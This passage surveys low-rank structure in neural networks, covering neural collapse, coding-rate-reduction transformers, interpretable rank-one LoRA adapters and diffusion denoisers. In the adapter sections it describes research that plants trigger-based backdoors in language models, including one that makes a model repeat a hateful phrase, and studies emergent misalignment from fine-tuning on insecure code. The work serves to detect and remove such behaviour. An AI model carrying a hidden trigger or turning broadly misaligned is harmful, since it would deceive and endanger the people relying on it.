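When an image classifier has trained for long enough, its last-layer activations occupy very few directions, in an arrangement that is known almost exactly. This state is called neural collapse. Balzano and colleagues suggested studying how it interacts with low rank because it is a rare case in which the meaning of a low-dimensional space is known in advance, namely that it separates the classes.

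Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) discovered neural collapse by continuing to train image classifiers long after the classifiers had stopped making mistakes on their training images. The loss keeps falling in this phase because the network can still become more confident. For their paper, *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, they trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven datasets. Each dataset's images were split equally among its classes.

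### The four properties

Let h be the activation that enters the last layer, μ_k its average over the training images of class k, and μ_G its average over all of them. The last layer computes a score w_k·h + b_k for each of the K classes and picks the highest. With m_k = μ_k − μ_G as the centred class average, Papyan and colleagues observed four trends:

- The spread within each class vanishes, so h → μ_k for every training image of class k.
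- The centred averages become equally long and equally far apart, with m_j·m_k / (‖m_j‖‖m_k‖) → −1/(K − 1) for every pair of classes.
- Each weight vector w_k lines up with its own class average, so w_k → c·m_k, with the same constant c for all classes.
- The network picks the class with the nearest average, so the class with the highest w_k·h + b_k is also the one with the smallest ‖h − μ_k‖.

The last property follows from the two before it. Expanding the squared distance gives

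‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2m_k·(h − μ_G) + ‖m_k‖².

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the third if the averages are equally long. The nearest average therefore belongs to the class with the largest m_k·(h − μ_G). This class also has the highest score if the constants b_k cancel the effect of μ_G.

### Nine dimensions for ten classes

The value −1/(K − 1) comes from the centring. The K centred averages add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too. If they all have length r and every pair has cosine c, then

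Kr² + K(K − 1)r²c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1).

For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. Because the vectors add up to zero, each is minus the sum of the others, and they span K − 1 dimensions. For three classes they form the triangle from the previous section, with 120 degrees between vectors. As with that triangle, an SVD of the class averages recovers the K − 1 dimensions they span but not the averages.

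A standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, has 512 dimensions in its last hidden layer but uses only nine after collapse. A classifier for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, still uses 999 of the usual 2,048 dimensions, so a collapsed layer has low rank only if there are few classes.

The *average* cosine is poor evidence of collapse because, by the calculation above, it is −1/(K − 1) for any centred vectors of equal length, however unequal their angles. Abrahao (2026) points this out in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, and had to withdraw some claims from an earlier version of the paper as a result. Papyan and colleagues also measured how much the angles varied, so their finding is unaffected.

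### Activations as free variables

To explain why such different networks end up in the same arrangement, theorists leave out almost the entire network. They assume that its earlier layers are flexible enough to produce any activation for any training image, so the activations can be treated as variables to optimise directly. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, minimise

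average loss of (Wh + b) + (λ_W/2)‖W‖² + (λ_H/2)‖H‖² + (λ_b/2)‖b‖²

over the last layer's weights W, its constants b and all the activations H. The loss is the usual one for classifiers, cross-entropy. Real training penalises the weights of the earlier layers rather than the activations, but small weights also keep the activations small.

Zhu and colleagues prove that if the classes are equally common and there are at least as many dimensions as classes, every best solution is fully collapsed. If there are more dimensions than classes, there are also no other local minima where training could get stuck. The penalties on W and H together act as a nuclear-norm penalty on the table of scores WH, as they do on the two factors of an attention head. Here the loss works against the penalty, because the scores must distinguish all K classes.

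The proof suggests that collapse should not depend on the training algorithm, and three quite different optimisers all produced it in a standard image classifier. The proof also suggests that the last layer needs no training. Zhu and colleagues fixed that layer's weights in the collapsed arrangement and reduced the activations to one dimension per class, which cut one network's memory use by over 20% without making it less accurate.

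However, this model leaves out the images. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020), which introduced the model, notes that its activations exist only for the training set and have "no hope of generalizing" to new images. Zhu and colleagues also found that collapse still occurs when the training labels are random. The last layer can therefore have the same geometry in a network that has learned to recognise dogs as in one that has memorised arbitrary labels.

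### From collapsed activations to low-rank weights

Collapse in the activations also lowers the rank of the weights. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, prove this with a short argument. When training with weight decay has converged, the pull of the decay on each matrix exactly balances the gradient of the loss:

λW = −G.

As in the bound by Galanti and colleagues, each training example contributes one rank-one matrix δzᵀ to G, where z is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If the activations have already collapsed before this layer, all images of a class have the same z and the same label, and so the same δ. The sum over 50,000 images then contains only ten distinct matrices, so G has rank at most ten, and so does W.

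If some spread remains within the classes, W is only close to such a matrix. Its distance from the nearest matrix of rank K is at most

(M/λ) × (average squared distance of the activations from their class averages),

where M measures how sharply the gradient changes with the activations. The bound contains the squared distance because deviations from an average cancel to first order. It applies to any grouping of the data into K clusters, not just to the labelled classes, provided that the labels within each cluster are also close together. Unlike the earlier bound, it doesn't become useless for large batches.

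Zangrando and colleagues trained four-layer networks on artificial data in ten clusters. When the clusters were tight enough, every matrix had a rank of essentially ten, and stronger weight decay brought the matrices closer to that rank. In practice the bound may be loose, since M can be large and λ is usually small. The bound also assumes that training has converged, and it doesn't restrict the layers before the collapse, where the network does most of its image processing.

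In the fully collapsed case, the argument also splits W into a sum of labelled rank-one pieces, one for each class, whose input direction is that class's average activation. The labels are easy to read but add little, because they are just the classes already listed as outputs.

### When an even lower rank is better

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) prove in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* that weight decay in deeper models favours a rank even lower than that of collapse. They treat activations several layers before the output as free variables, then apply the remaining layers, including the nonlinear functions between them. Their networks have no constant offsets, so full collapse means that the uncentred class averages are at right angles to each other and have rank K.

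Their alternative uses far fewer dimensions. For ten classes it needs five units, because five units form ten pairs and each class switches on a different pair. The intermediate layers have rank five instead of ten.

The last hidden layer then has to tell all ten classes apart. It has one unit per pair, and before the nonlinear function the unit for a given pair has these values, up to scale:

- −2 for the class with the same pair
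- 0 for the six classes that share one unit with it
- 2 for the three classes that share none

The table of these values for all ten units and all ten classes still has rank five. The nonlinear function sets negative numbers to zero. This changes only the ten entries of −2 but raises the rank to ten. The output layer can then give every class its own score.

The same construction works for larger K with a rank of about √(2K). Súkeník and colleagues prove that it has a lower training loss than full collapse when there are at least four layers and six classes, or three layers and ten classes. The loss is lower because penalizing many matrices in a row is close to penalizing rank. Súkeník and colleagues also prove that the best solutions have no spread within classes in the last hidden layer, so they keep the first property of collapse and lose only the equal spacing.

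They then checked which solutions training finds. The first row of the table shows the simplified model, and the others show real image classifiers with a few fully connected layers at the end. Full collapse would give a rank of ten in every row.

| Setting, all with ten classes | Rank of the class averages |
|---|---|
| Free activations, four layers | 5–8 |
| CIFAR-10, penalties as in the theory | 5–6 |
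| CIFAR-10, ordinary weight decay | 8–9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), ordinary weight decay | 5–7 |

The ranks are for intermediate layers. In some runs, including one on MNIST, training found exactly the arrangement in pairs. But the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks needed a weight decay of 0.08, which is 160 times the value Papyan and colleagues used on that dataset. In the simplified model, weak weight decay and wide layers often led to full collapse even though it was not the best solution. The result therefore changes how we explain collapse more than whether we should expect to see it.

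*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extends the result from squared error to cross-entropy. Garrod and Keating argue that collapse is still common because collapsed solutions are more prevalent than others among the points where training can settle. Zangrando and colleagues do prove that collapse is optimal across the intermediate layers of some networks, but one of their conditions rules out ranks below the number of classes.

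Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) reach a different conclusion for transformers and residual networks, which both add each layer's output to a running vector. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, they prove that the best solutions are approximately collapsed, and more closely so in deeper networks. The conclusions probably differ because a residual network can pass an activation on unchanged without using any weights, so a high rank is no longer penalized at every layer.

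The arrangement in pairs also shows that a lower rank can give fewer directions but make each one harder to explain. Each of the five units responds to four of the ten classes. An analyst who found a unit that responds to cars, frogs, ships and horses might look for a property those classes share. In the simplified model there is no such property, because the model does not include the inputs and any assignment of classes to pairs has the same loss.

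### Language models do not meet the conditions

Predicting the next token is also a classification task, with one class per token. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which collapse normally appears, and language models meet none of them. In the paper's experiments, the training text had 29,233 different tokens, while the widest model had 1,024 dimensions, which leaves room for at most 1,025 equally spaced points. Some tokens were much more common than others. The same words could also continue in different ways. For example, over half the sequences began with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continued with a comma. Finally, language models usually train too briefly to reach zero error.

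More dimensions or longer training would not solve the third problem. The sentences "She put on her coat" and "He forgot to bring his coat" end in the same word, but "shoes" was also likely in the first and "keys" in the second. The model's predictions depend only on its final activation. If that activation were the same before every "coat", the model would have to make the same predictions in both sentences, including for "shoes" and "keys". Activations can therefore collapse fully only if the next word is certain.

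Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with 3 to 205 million parameters on simple children's stories, and measured the four properties:

- The measured spread within classes fell sharply in larger models.
- Class averages became more evenly spread over the sphere, although the variation among their cosines grew.
- The output weights did *not* line up with the class averages as the models grew.
- The model's top prediction agreed more often with the nearest class average.

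The first of these results depends on an unusual measure. Wu and Papyan divide the spread within two classes by the squared distance between their averages, as is standard, but then divide by the squared distance again. Doubling every activation therefore cuts their measure to a quarter, although the standard ratio doesn't change. They also report that the class average vectors get longer in wider models, which would lower the measure even if the shape of the activations stayed the same. Abrahao found a large trend with model size using the same kind of measure, but the trend disappeared with the standard one.

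To separate collapse from model size, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one small model, changing only the order of the training data. Copies with lower loss on new text agreed more often with the nearest class average, and this agreement accounted for 49% of the variation in loss. The spread within classes accounted for 19%, but the evidence for this is weak because the p-value was 0.0485 and they tested seven properties.

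### Where the variance goes

Abrahao measured how the variance is divided in 14 models from three families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao took activations from just before the final layer and grouped them by the next token, then into ten broader categories of tokens.

| Source of the variance | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same token | 79–91% | 69% |
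| Different tokens in the same category | 4–11% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

The shares show no consistent trend with model size, whereas the first share should be smaller in larger models if collapse were merely incomplete. Grouping by about 25,000 tokens instead of 500 also hardly changed the shares.

Abrahao also proves that some of this variance is necessary. Suppose a category contains just two tokens, such as "he" and "she". If the model's choice between them depends on the context, then the difference between their scores has to vary, and so does the activation. The average squared distance of the activations from their mean is at least

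16q(1 − q)I / R².

Here q is the average probability of the first token, given that one of the two comes next. I measures how much the context reveals about which of the two it will be, and R is an upper bound on the length of the difference between the two tokens' output weights. If the context reveals nothing, I is zero and the activations may collapse.

Abrahao tested an intermediate step of the proof, a lower limit on the variance of the score difference, on 286 pairs of tokens in four models. The limit held for every pair, but the typical variance was 21 times larger. The theorem therefore explains why the spread can't vanish but not why it is so large. Token averages were farther apart in categories where the context matters more for the choice of token, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.85 when there were more than ten categories. The total spread within a category did not follow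 this pattern, presumably because it also reflects all the other information in the context about the next word.

### Readable structure that collapse removes

Equal spacing can also destroy information about how the classes are related. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) show this with artificial languages in *Structure Before Collapse*. In the simplest language, every input contains a shade of red or blue and a variety of one of four shapes, and the model has to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels indicates that a red circle and a red square share a color.

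Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape nevertheless had closer activations than inputs that shared neither. In some models, these two properties explained nearly all of the similarities between activations. With more training, the larger models moved towards collapse, where a red circle is as far from a red square as from a blue star.

The early arrangement has lower rank than the collapsed one and is easier to interpret. In its ideal form, it takes four dimensions, one for colour and three for shape, while eight collapsed classes take seven. After collapse, a direction still separates red from blue, but an equivalent direction exists for each of the 35 ways to divide eight classes into two groups of four, so the geometry doesn't show that the model ever used colour.

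Zhao and colleagues reproduced this sequence in a much simpler model, which adds up one learned vector per input word and scales the sum to a fixed length. Without the scaling, the model kept the arrangement by colour and shape. The free-activation model goes straight to collapse because it contains no words that two inputs could share.

The toy models trained on the same few hundred or thousand examples up to 10,000 times, while language models train on most of their text only once or a few times. Abrahao's results suggest that language models keep some of the structure that the toy models lost. In the Pythia family, the share of variance between categories rose to 15–21% within the first thousand training steps, then fell to about 6%. In four of the six models tested, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. OLMo-2, a model from another family, followed a similar course and met three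 of four criteria that Abrahao had set in advance.

### What collapse explains

The last layer of a fully collapsed classifier can be explained completely. A person can label every class average, and choosing the class with the nearest average reproduces the network's decisions on its training images. Few other low-rank explanations are as readable and as faithful to the network.

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the activations of test images do not collapse in the same way as those of training images, and that in several settings more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on test images or new tasks. Papyan and colleagues had found that accuracy on test images and resistance to deliberately misleading images improved as collapse progressed. Both results are correlations, and the experiments with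 random labels show that collapse alone cannot guarantee good performance.

The account also doesn't explain how the earlier layers turn a photograph into a "dog" activation, only how the last layer turns that activation into the answer "dog". If the network recognised some dogs by their ears and others by the grass around them, that difference has disappeared from a collapsed layer. An analyst has to look for it in earlier layers or in the deviations that remain for new images.

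### One subspace per class

Another line of research changes the training objective so that each class keeps some internal variety. *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations* (2020) proposes the principle of maximal coding rate reduction. The coding rate of n activations with d dimensions, the columns of a matrix Z, is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/nε²) ZZᵀ) = ½ Σ log(1 + dσᵢ²/(nε²)),

where σᵢ are the singular values of Z. This is roughly the amount of information needed to record each activation with an error of at most ε. It is large when the activations spread over many directions. Training maximises the rate of the whole set minus the average rate of the classes:

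ΔR = R(Z) − Σ (n_k/n) R(Z_k),

where Z_k contains the n_k activations of class k. The size of the activations is fixed, since otherwise the network could raise ΔR simply by making them longer.

To see what this rewards, take two classes of equal size, each with a total squared size of 8, and choose ε so that d/(nε²) = 1.

| Arrangement of the two classes | R(Z) | Average class rate | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
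| Both spread evenly over the same plane | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
| Each at a single point, at right angles | 2.20 | 1.42 | 0.78 |
| Each spread evenly over its own plane, with the planes at right angles | 3.22 | 2.20 | 1.02 |

Separating the classes improves the objective, and spreading each class over its own plane improves it further. The objective gives each class its own low-dimensional subspace, in which different kinds of dog, for example, can remain distinct, whereas neural collapse would leave each class at a single point.

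The subspaces have class labels, but the axes within them don't, because rotating a class within its subspace leaves the coding rate unchanged. The formula also comes from the case where the data have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. *PRISM* (2026), which builds a transformer on the same principle, uses the formula only as an approximate measure of volume.

### Transformers built from the objective

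Changing the objective doesn't explain what the layers do. One way to explain them is to derive them from the objective, so that each layer performs one step of optimising it. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) traces this approach from ReduNet (2022), whose layers are steps of rate reduction, to a transformer called CRATE.

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) introduced CRATE. Its objective is to minimise

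λ‖Z‖₀ + Rᶜ(Z; U) − R(Z),

where the columns of Z are now tokens and ‖Z‖₀ counts their nonzero entries. Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates after projecting the tokens onto a set of learned subspaces U. The subspaces belong to attention heads, not to classes, so they no longer come with labels. In each layer, an attention step moves the tokens closer to the subspaces, and a second step, in place of the usual MLP, rewrites them with fewer nonzero entries. Ordinary training sets the subspaces and the directions used in the second step.

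There is some evidence that CRATE is easier to interpret. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023), outlines of objects appeared inside a CRATE model trained only to classify images. A longer paper, also called *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), reports that CRATE's internal representations have clearer meanings than those of ordinary transformers. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual neurons in language models.

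It is less clear that the objective explains what a trained CRATE does. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), each layer lowers both the coding rate in the subspaces and the number of nonzero entries, as intended. But *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024) measured the whole objective on small photographs. In untrained models, the objective fell over roughly the first nine layers and then rose. Training made it higher, possibly because too much compression discards information that the task needs. Both findings can be true because the whole objective also contains −R(Z), where R(Z) is the total rate. A layer that improves the other two terms still raises the objective if it reduces R(Z) by more than their combined improvement.

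The step that reduces the number of nonzero entries may be what makes the neurons readable, because sparsity, unlike the coding rate, gives individual coordinates a special role. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* reports that CRATE predicts text less well than GPT-2 and identifies the same step as the likely cause.

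## Reading what fine-tuning changed

CRATE is simple by design, but using it requires training a new model. Fine-tuning allows a less demanding approach, where the original model stays as it is and only the change to it has to be simple. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) work this way, and in 2025 researchers began training rank-one adapters in order to interpret them.

### One number times one vector

LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and adds a trainable product to it:

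W + (α/r) BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n. The constant α sets the adapter's strength. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training changes B. The adapter has r(m + n) trainable numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank one, that is 8,192 instead of 16.8 million.

At rank one, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ, so for an input x the adapter adds

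α (a·x) b.

At each token, the whole effect of a rank-one adapter is to add a fixed vector b to the layer's output, scaled by the number a·x, where x is the layer's input. An analyst can record a·x over many texts to see what the adapter responds to, and study b to see what the adapter adds to the output.

A rank-one adapter avoids two difficulties with larger matrices. Switching it off restores the original model exactly, so the analyst doesn't have to approximate anything. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* that its directions are also unique apart from their scale and sign, whereas directions at higher ranks can be mixed without changing BA. But the researchers expect a rank-one adapter to respond to unrelated things, because one direction has to carry everything the matrix learned.

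### A reasoning model in 448 numbers

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct to do this using 1,000 worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They put a rank-one adapter on each of four attention matrices and three MLP matrices in every layer. The 448 adapters together have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

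| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between the adapters and full fine-tuning there is three problems.

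To find out what the adapters respond to, Ward and colleagues recorded the adapters' 448 activations at each token of the training texts. For each adapter, a language model read the 64 passages with the strongest activations, wrote a label of up to ten words and judged how well the passages fitted it. One adapter responds to "Wait", a word reasoning models often use when they begin to reconsider, and another to single-letter variables. The language model rated 22% of the adapters as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for the original model's MLP neurons. A sparse autoencoder trained on all 448 activations found about 2,000 features, and 62% got the top rating. The features are therefore easier to interpret than the adapters, even though each adapter has only one direction.

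Ward and colleagues also switched adapters off. Switching off those in layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 affected the predictions most. The model still did better than the original without any of the attention adapters, but without the MLP adapters it fell below the original on one benchmark and did poorly on the other two.

These ablations show which adapters matter but don't test the labels. Ward and colleagues tried to test the labels by steering the model along the adapters' directions, but the results were inconclusive. They had to use more than 50 times the normal strength to see an effect, and the model then tended to output "Wait" and backtrack. The labels are also based only on training texts, and the same language model that wrote the labels also graded them.

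### When the read direction doesn't matter

The label of a read direction explains something only if a·x varies in a way that affects the output. If a·x is about 2 at every token, the adapter adds roughly the same vector, 2αb, at every token, regardless of what a represents.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studies fine-tuned models that act on conclusions scattered across their training data, even on tasks far from that data. In many cases, the LoRA adapter added a nearly constant steering vector, and training such a vector directly gave the same generalisation. This was true even of backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt is supposed to switch a behaviour on. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) applies the same analysis to models fine-tuned on insecure code.

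Some of the gain in reasoning may also arise this way. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained steering vectors improved mathematics scores about as much as full fine-tuning in nearly all the combinations of model and dataset tested. LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases. Part of the benefit of Ward and colleagues' adapters could therefore come from the average values of the adapters' 448 numbers. Setting an adapter to zero removes both the averages and the variation around them. Replacing each number with its average would separate the two and show how much the labels of the read directions can explain.

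### Adapters with known triggers

Nobody knows the correct labels for the reasoning adapters, so De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues built 48 rank-one adapters for Qwen3.6-27B whose correct labels were known in advance (*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, 2026). Each adapter makes the model produce a short list of related words after a trigger. The trigger is a theme, such as Norway or violins, for 32 adapters and a three-digit code for the other 16. For example, one adapter makes the model respond to "864" with "briar rose, sleeping beauty, enchanted kingdom". On new prompts, the adapters fired on more than 95% of triggers and rarely on anything else.

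De Schamphelaere and colleagues read the directions by training a second language model to write text that strongly activates any given direction. Anyone can check whether a text does so by running the original model on it. For the thematic adapters, 69% of the texts written for the read direction named the trigger, compared with 49% of the best matches from a search of web text. For the numeric adapters, 0% of the written texts and 5% of the best matches named it.

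The 69% also depends on knowing the direction's sign. Reversing both a and b gives the same adapter, so an investigator who didn't know the trigger would have to consider both signs, and the share of texts naming the trigger would fall to 35%. The numeric adapters are a more serious problem, because neither method could recover their codes from the one direction that each adapter reads, even though they detect those codes almost as reliably as the thematic adapters detect their themes.

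### A rank-one route to misalignment

Models trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, sometimes start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that a single rank-one adapter was enough to produce it. They also reported a sharp transition during training, which they associated with a rotation of the adapter's write direction. In a companion paper, they found that models fine-tuned on different data converge on similar directions for misalignment.

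The rotation now looks like a poor explanation. Masiak and colleagues cite work by Isayama and colleagues (2026) in which the write direction also rotated during training on harmless data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with a single rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, alternating between risky and safe financial advice. The adapter turned abruptly at around step 200 of the first phase, but this didn't coincide with the rise in misalignment, and nothing similar happened in the later phases. The comparison is loose, though, because the misalignment scores come from a run with rank-32 adapters.

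Rao and colleagues also found that one behavioural result was largely an artefact of answer length. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were similar, the model could become misaligned again.

There is better evidence that a direction in the activations matters. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, estimated such a direction by subtracting a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. In a version of Qwen2.5-32B fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice, removing this direction cut misaligned answers by about half, from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction made no real difference.

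### Adapters with more directions

An adapter of higher rank can also have well-defined directions if only a few of them act on each token. TopKLoRA, a method by Masiak and colleagues, sets the negative entries of Ax to zero and keeps only the largest of the rest, for example 8 out of 64. Mixing the directions would change which entries are largest, so the directions are again unique apart from order and scale.

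Masiak and colleagues used these adapters to plant a backdoor that makes the model repeat a hateful phrase whenever the prompt starts with a certain tag. They then looked for a small set of directions that was necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. With adapters in nine layers of Gemma-2-2B, this set typically made up 7.4% of the adapter's directions, compared with 69.4% for ordinary LoRA. Removing the set eliminated the backdoor and kept 98% of the model's gain in following instructions, compared with 28% for ordinary LoRA.

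Masiak and colleagues' method locates the backdoor, but the search requires knowing the trigger, and they didn't try to interpret what each direction does.

Ordinary adapters may also rely on only a few directions for each token. *How Many Ranks Does a Token Need?* (2026) reports that a trained adapter's responses to a token consist of a few large values on top of noise that is no more spread out than an untrained adapter's. A method that suppresses the noise used an average of 8.6 of 32 directions per token and outperformed LoRA by 2.2–3.2 points.

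### Rescaling pieces that already have labels

An adapter adds new directions, which an analyst can label only after training. If someone has already split the original weights into labelled pieces, fine-tuning can instead change only the strengths of those pieces, so the labels exist before fine-tuning starts.

In 2026 a researcher tried this on the 67-million-parameter language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, aiming to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving its English. Rescaling 16 pieces linked to German also damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian. The likely reason is that nearly all the pieces had labels referring to foreign languages in general, and only one had a label referring to German alone.

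The researcher then trained a single number, the strength of that piece. About four German tokens were enough to reduce German predictions to the level of uniform guessing, with little harm to English. Rank-one adapters on every matrix needed 32 tokens. The comparison is biased in favor of the single piece, because finding and labelling it had already used German text.

The side effects are more informative because they test the label "German" on languages absent from the training data. If the label was accurate, French, Spanish and Italian should all have survived. French and Spanish were almost unaffected, whereas the adapters usually damaged them. Italian did not survive, and a closer look at the piece showed that it also responds to Italian. The method can only strengthen, weaken or invert what the model already has, so it would not suit fine-tuning that has to teach something new.

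### What ordinary fine-tuning does instead

If a rank-one adapter produces a behaviour, a small change is enough to produce it. Ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, may produce the same behaviour in a different way.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of weight matrices in RoBERTa and Llama models before and after both kinds of training. Full fine-tuning adjusted the existing singular vectors slightly. LoRA added new ones with large singular values, which the paper calls intruder dimensions because they have a low cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix. The original vectors span the whole space, but a new direction can have a low cosine similarity with each of them if it is spread thinly over thousands. In Llama 2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at LoRA ranks up to at least 256.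 At rank 2,048, the model trained on mathematics had none.

Most of the intruders' strength was unnecessary for the task. In a Llama 2-7B model trained on mathematics, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. Test accuracy fell by 0.1%, and a third of the damage fine-tuning had done to general text prediction disappeared. An analyst who looked for the most prominent new direction in such a matrix would therefore find one whose size is more a side effect of LoRA than a requirement of the task.

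Existing tools can also miss new directions. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) finds that the features an adapter uses lie about 74 degrees away from the original model's, whatever the adapter's rank. It warns that sparse autoencoders trained on the original model may fail to capture what the adapter contributes.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, also makes high-rank changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that it altered only 5–30% of the parameters in ten language models, but that the updates to almost all matrices were nearly full-rank. But *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the few strongest singular directions of such updates account for a substantial part of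 the improvement.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the strongest rank-one piece of each update and scales it up to the size of the whole update. If that piece accounted for 10% of the update's squared size, it would become 3.2 times as strong as in the trained model. A good score would then show the effect of the amplified piece, which may be larger than its original effect.

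Drake and Eberstadt made the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, then measured how often it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. They also measured the cosine between the overall shift in the model's activations and the misalignment direction.

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
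|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

Full fine-tuning moved the model slightly away from the direction that LoRA moved it towards. Even at rank one, where the cosine was 0.17, only 3% of the squared shift lay along this direction. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it strengthens a general tendency towards misalignment that the model already has. If they are right, the low rank that makes an adapter readable also changes what it learns.

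The pattern may not be general. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, misalignment stayed low at every rank. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* reports that misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks instead of falling steadily. The training data also matters. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were misaligned. When Drake and Eberstadt truncated that update to its strongest singular directions, misalignment rose steadily with the number they kept and came close to its full level only at high rank, so full fine-tuning produced the behaviour through far more directions than a rank-one adapter has.

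## Low-rank structure in diffusion models

Adapters can fine-tune image generators as well as language models, and a person can judge what a direction does in an image generator by looking at the pictures. Balzano and colleagues suggested that low rank might make diffusion models, the main kind of image generator, easier to understand. Most of the evidence concerns how the model's output responds to small changes in its input, and much less concerns the weights.

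### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, researchers add random noise to images and train a network, the denoiser, to estimate the clean image from the noisy one. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise, estimates a clean image, moves part of the way towards it, and repeats this with less and less noise. The noise level t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a clean image).

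Training minimises the squared error, so the best estimate is the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. If a noisy image fits a smiling face and a serious face equally well, the best estimate is a blurred face halfway between them. The estimate sharpens as the noise falls and fewer clean images remain possible.

The denoiser's Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so the Jacobian has 9.4 million entries.

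### Why the best denoiser has low rank

Suppose every clean image has the form Ua, where the columns of U are r perpendicular unit vectors and the r entries of a are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The noisy image is x = Ua + noise, where the noise has variance s² in every direction.

Outside the r-dimensional subspace, x contains nothing but noise. That noise is independent of the noise inside the subspace, so the best denoiser discards it. Inside, each coordinate of Uᵀx is a signal of variance 1 plus noise of variance s². Multiplying it by a number c gives an average squared error of (1 − c)² + c²s², which is smallest at c = 1/(1 + s²). For Gaussian data no nonlinear estimate does better, so the best denoiser is

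D(x) = UUᵀx / (1 + s²).

Its Jacobian is UUᵀ/(1 + s²), which has rank r at every noise level. Its r nonzero singular values are all equal, so an SVD finds the subspace but returns arbitrary axes within it.

If the data vary by different amounts along the r directions, with variances λ₁, λ₂, …, the factor for direction i becomes λᵢ/(λᵢ + s²). The singular vectors are then the principal components of the data. The factors depend on the noise:

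| Variance of the data along a direction | Factor at s² = 0.0001 | Factor at s² = 0.25 | Factor at s² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.002 |

With very little noise, even the weakest direction counts fully. With more noise it disappears, and the effective rank drops from three to two.

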